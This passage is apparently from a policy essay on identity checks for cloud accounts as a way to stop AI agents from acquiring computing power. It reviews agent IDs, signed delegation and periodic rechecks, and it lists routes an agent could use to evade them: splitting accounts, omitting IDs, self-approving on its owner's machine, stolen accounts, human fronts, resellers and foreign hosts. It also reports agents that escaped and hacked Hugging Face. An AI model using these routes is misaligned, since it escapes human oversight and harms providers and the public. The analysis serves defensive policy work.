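Export controls already use such a threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in, or with a parent company in, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance (a measure of chip speed) of 12,000,000, or about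 760 Nvidia H100 chips. An agent could do a great deal with one chip, so a rule for agents would need a much lower threshold.

The export rule also adds together the computing power of linked data centres, so companies can't avoid the threshold by dividing up the work. Cloud providers would have a similar problem with agents that opened many small accounts. But an agent that needed 20 accounts instead of one would have to pay for each and avoid leaving links between them, so ordinary defences against bulk fraud would become useful again.

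Adler and colleagues would use personhood credentials instead, so that a provider could limit each person to one account without learning their name. This would work well for a free trial or a discussion forum. It wouldn't satisfy a rule that requires an identified customer, because the provider would have nobody to contact if the account caused harm. One-per-person limits are also less effective against an agent that needs to borrow only one credential than against someone who wants thousands of accounts.

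### Identifying the agent

Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed giving AI agents identifiers. Their *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that could link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the company that runs the agent as a service). Their *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) would give each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, its own ID, much as each aircraft of the same model has its own registration.

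Agent IDs could help a provider respond to abuse without punishing everyone who uses the same AI model. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that divides a harmful task among several smaller agents. Investigators could use the smaller agents' IDs to trace the task back to the first agent, even if each part looked harmless.

But an agent can avoid attention by leaving off its ID and using an ordinary browser. A provider that deals only with agents could refuse any visitor without an ID, but cloud providers also have human customers, so a visitor without one could be a person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that such businesses would find it harder to require IDs, and that thieves could steal them. IDs would therefore be most useful for agents whose developers and users already want to follow the rules.

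### Asking for signed permission

Signed delegation more directly addresses who authorised the account. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific person, and that this person has allowed the specific action.

At signup, the owner might log in to a company that has already verified their identity and approve a statement that a particular agent may open one account at a particular provider before midnight and spend up to $100 a month. The company would digitally sign the statement, and the agent would present it to the provider, which would check the signature, the limits and the expiry time. If the agent had changed $100 to $1,000, the signature would no longer match.

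Much of the technology already exists. South and colleagues compare their proposal to the way people let an app read their online calendar. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google system for agents' payments, in which the user signs a "mandate" tied to the contents of a transaction. Other researchers have added a step that makes each mandate valid only once, so an agent can't reuse it for a second purchase. *Provable Authority* also proposes checking an agent's permission against its company's records of who may approve what. That could prevent an employee's agent from opening an account without the employer's knowledge.

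Agents often pass work to other agents, and a signed permission can limit those agents too. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), cryptography can prevent an agent from passing on more authority than it received. Withdrawing permission is more complicated when several people share one agent. In one system the survey describes, the agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of permission remains valid.

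A signature can't show that the owner understood the request or approved it personally. An agent that controls its owner's computer might be able to press the approval button itself. Requiring a fingerprint or face scan on a separate phone would help, but owners who receive 20 requests a day may stop reading them, and many will probably sign broad permissions to avoid being asked.

As with logins from other companies, the system is only as reliable as the least careful company whose signatures the provider accepts, so the provider or a regulator would have to decide which companies to trust. The review *AI Identity* (2026) found in April that no technical standard covered delegation from beginning to end.

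Even so, signed delegation fits the third version of the rule best. A provider could accept ordinary signups from people for small accounts, require signed permission from declared agents, and verify a person's identity once an account became large. An undeclared agent could still pose as a person and open a small account, but it would have to pass a stricter check before renting much computing power.

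### Checking again later

The provider could also repeat some checks after signup. The 2024 proposal would require it to check periodically that customers' details were accurate. AWS already makes owners renew a coding agent's access in a browser after 90 days. A repeated check can reveal that an account's supposed owner has disappeared or never existed, even if the original documents were convincing.

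Deciding how often to repeat identity checks is hard in banking too. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) reports that the US Treasury's financial crime agency proposed in November to change how often banks must collect information about the owners of business accounts. Frequent checks would be riskier for cloud customers than for most bank customers. A hospital's booking system could go offline because the employee who opened the account had left and nobody saw the email requesting a new check. A provider could stop an account that misses a check from renting more servers while leaving its existing ones running, but an agent with a false identity would then keep its servers too.

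### Ways to avoid signup altogether

An agent can also get computing power without becoming a new customer, most obviously by using someone else's account. A signup check can't stop an intruder who logs in as an existing customer. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology policy think tank ITIF doubts that the US proposal would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used valid accounts to stay hidden in American networks.

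An agent capable of serious hacking may not need to sign up for an account, because it could break into someone else's computers instead. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, by exploiting weaknesses in its software. According to METR, about 700 agents took part. The attack doesn't show that they could have kept control of the computers for long.

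An agent might also find a willing human partner. Americans have lent their identities to North Korean workers for money, so some people would presumably lend theirs to an AI agent, perhaps without knowing it was software. The agent would need to pay or persuade its partner, who could report it, ask for more money or keep the account.

Resellers offer a third route. Under the proposal, American providers would have to make their foreign resellers identify customers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explained that the providers would be responsible for the resellers' compliance as well as their own. A provider that knew a reseller hadn't fixed its failings would have to end the relationship within 30 days. This could work for an established business with a contract, but it would do little about resellers of AI access who open ordinary accounts in bulk and don't tell the provider they are reselling.

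The agent could also go to a provider abroad. The proposal covers only American providers and their resellers. When China tightened its rules, spammers moved from Chinese to Russian web addresses within weeks. The United States has more influence over advanced chips than over ordinary servers. The November export rule applies to certain American chips wherever they are, so the government could in principle set conditions on foreign data centres that use them. It couldn't do the same for every small company that rents out old servers, which are good enough for an agent to host a website or store files.

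An agent with access to its company's main AWS account doesn't need to sign up as a new customer, so the owner's limits on what the agent can do matter far more than a signup rule.

### What an imperfect rule could still do

Supporters of a rule can fairly reply that these routes are harder than filling in a form. Stealing an account takes skill and may alert its owner, and finding a human partner takes time and leaves a witness. A rule would make self-opened accounts less common if it pushed less determined or less capable agents towards routes where they were likely to fail.

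Delaying approval of new accounts could also help. British government staff stopped the agents in the July hacking test within an hour of noticing unusual activity. If a provider had taken a day to approve an agent's account in a case like that, the agent might never have used it. A delay would help less when nobody is looking for the agent, because it can wait for approval.

The US proposal would make providers keep payment details and network addresses for at least two years after closing an account, which would help investigators after an incident. Even if the name on a self-opened account is false, these records could lead to the computer where the agent was running, or to another victim. Investigators could also compare records from several providers, which might reveal that one agent had used the same invented identity more than once.

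Making identified owners responsible for their agents' accounts would bring the clearest benefit. An owner who had to pay for any damage would have good reason to set a spending limit and check what the agent had opened. That could prevent many cases where an agent goes further than its owner intended, which may well be more common than cases where an agent invents a customer. Lawmakers would still have to decide how to divide blame between an owner who took sensible precautions and the company that made the agent.

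The size of these benefits is uncertain, and no published measurements of India's order to cloud companies help to estimate it. A government that introduced a similar rule could learn more by running covert tests before and after the rule took effect.

### Privacy and exclusion

A rule that covered every cloud account would affect many human customers as well as AI agents. Journalists, political activists and people hiding from a violent partner may have good reasons to run a website without giving its host their name. The US proposal would also require providers to record the network addresses from which foreign customers manage their accounts, which can reveal roughly where a customer was each time they logged in.

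The proposal would let a provider keep a description of an identity document instead of a copy, so hackers who broke into its systems wouldn't necessarily get passport pictures. With signed delegation, the provider might not need the document at all if another company had already checked it and agreed to identify the owner if a court ordered it to. But that company could learn where its users open accounts, unless the system's designers prevented it.

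The cost would also weigh more heavily on small providers. A large provider can spread the cost of an identity system across millions of customers, while a small hosting company might have to buy one or stop accepting foreign customers. The Chamber of Commerce asked the government to assess the cost to small businesses, and i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, said it had "grave concerns" about the proposal. Both speak for companies that would have to pay, but their concern about small providers is reasonable.

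Signed delegation could also exclude people who run agents on their own computers with free software, if providers accept signatures only from a few large technology companies. These people could still open accounts by hand, but their agents couldn't do it for them. The AI AGENT Act's public register might help, since it would let smaller companies qualify by meeting the same published standards, but a hobbyist may not have the time or money to register.

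Any of these systems would need a way for honest customers to appeal. The proposal would require providers to plan for redress when they couldn't verify someone. A customer with unusual documents may only be able to open an account by talking to a patient employee on the phone, but such a call can also let someone open an account under an invented identity.
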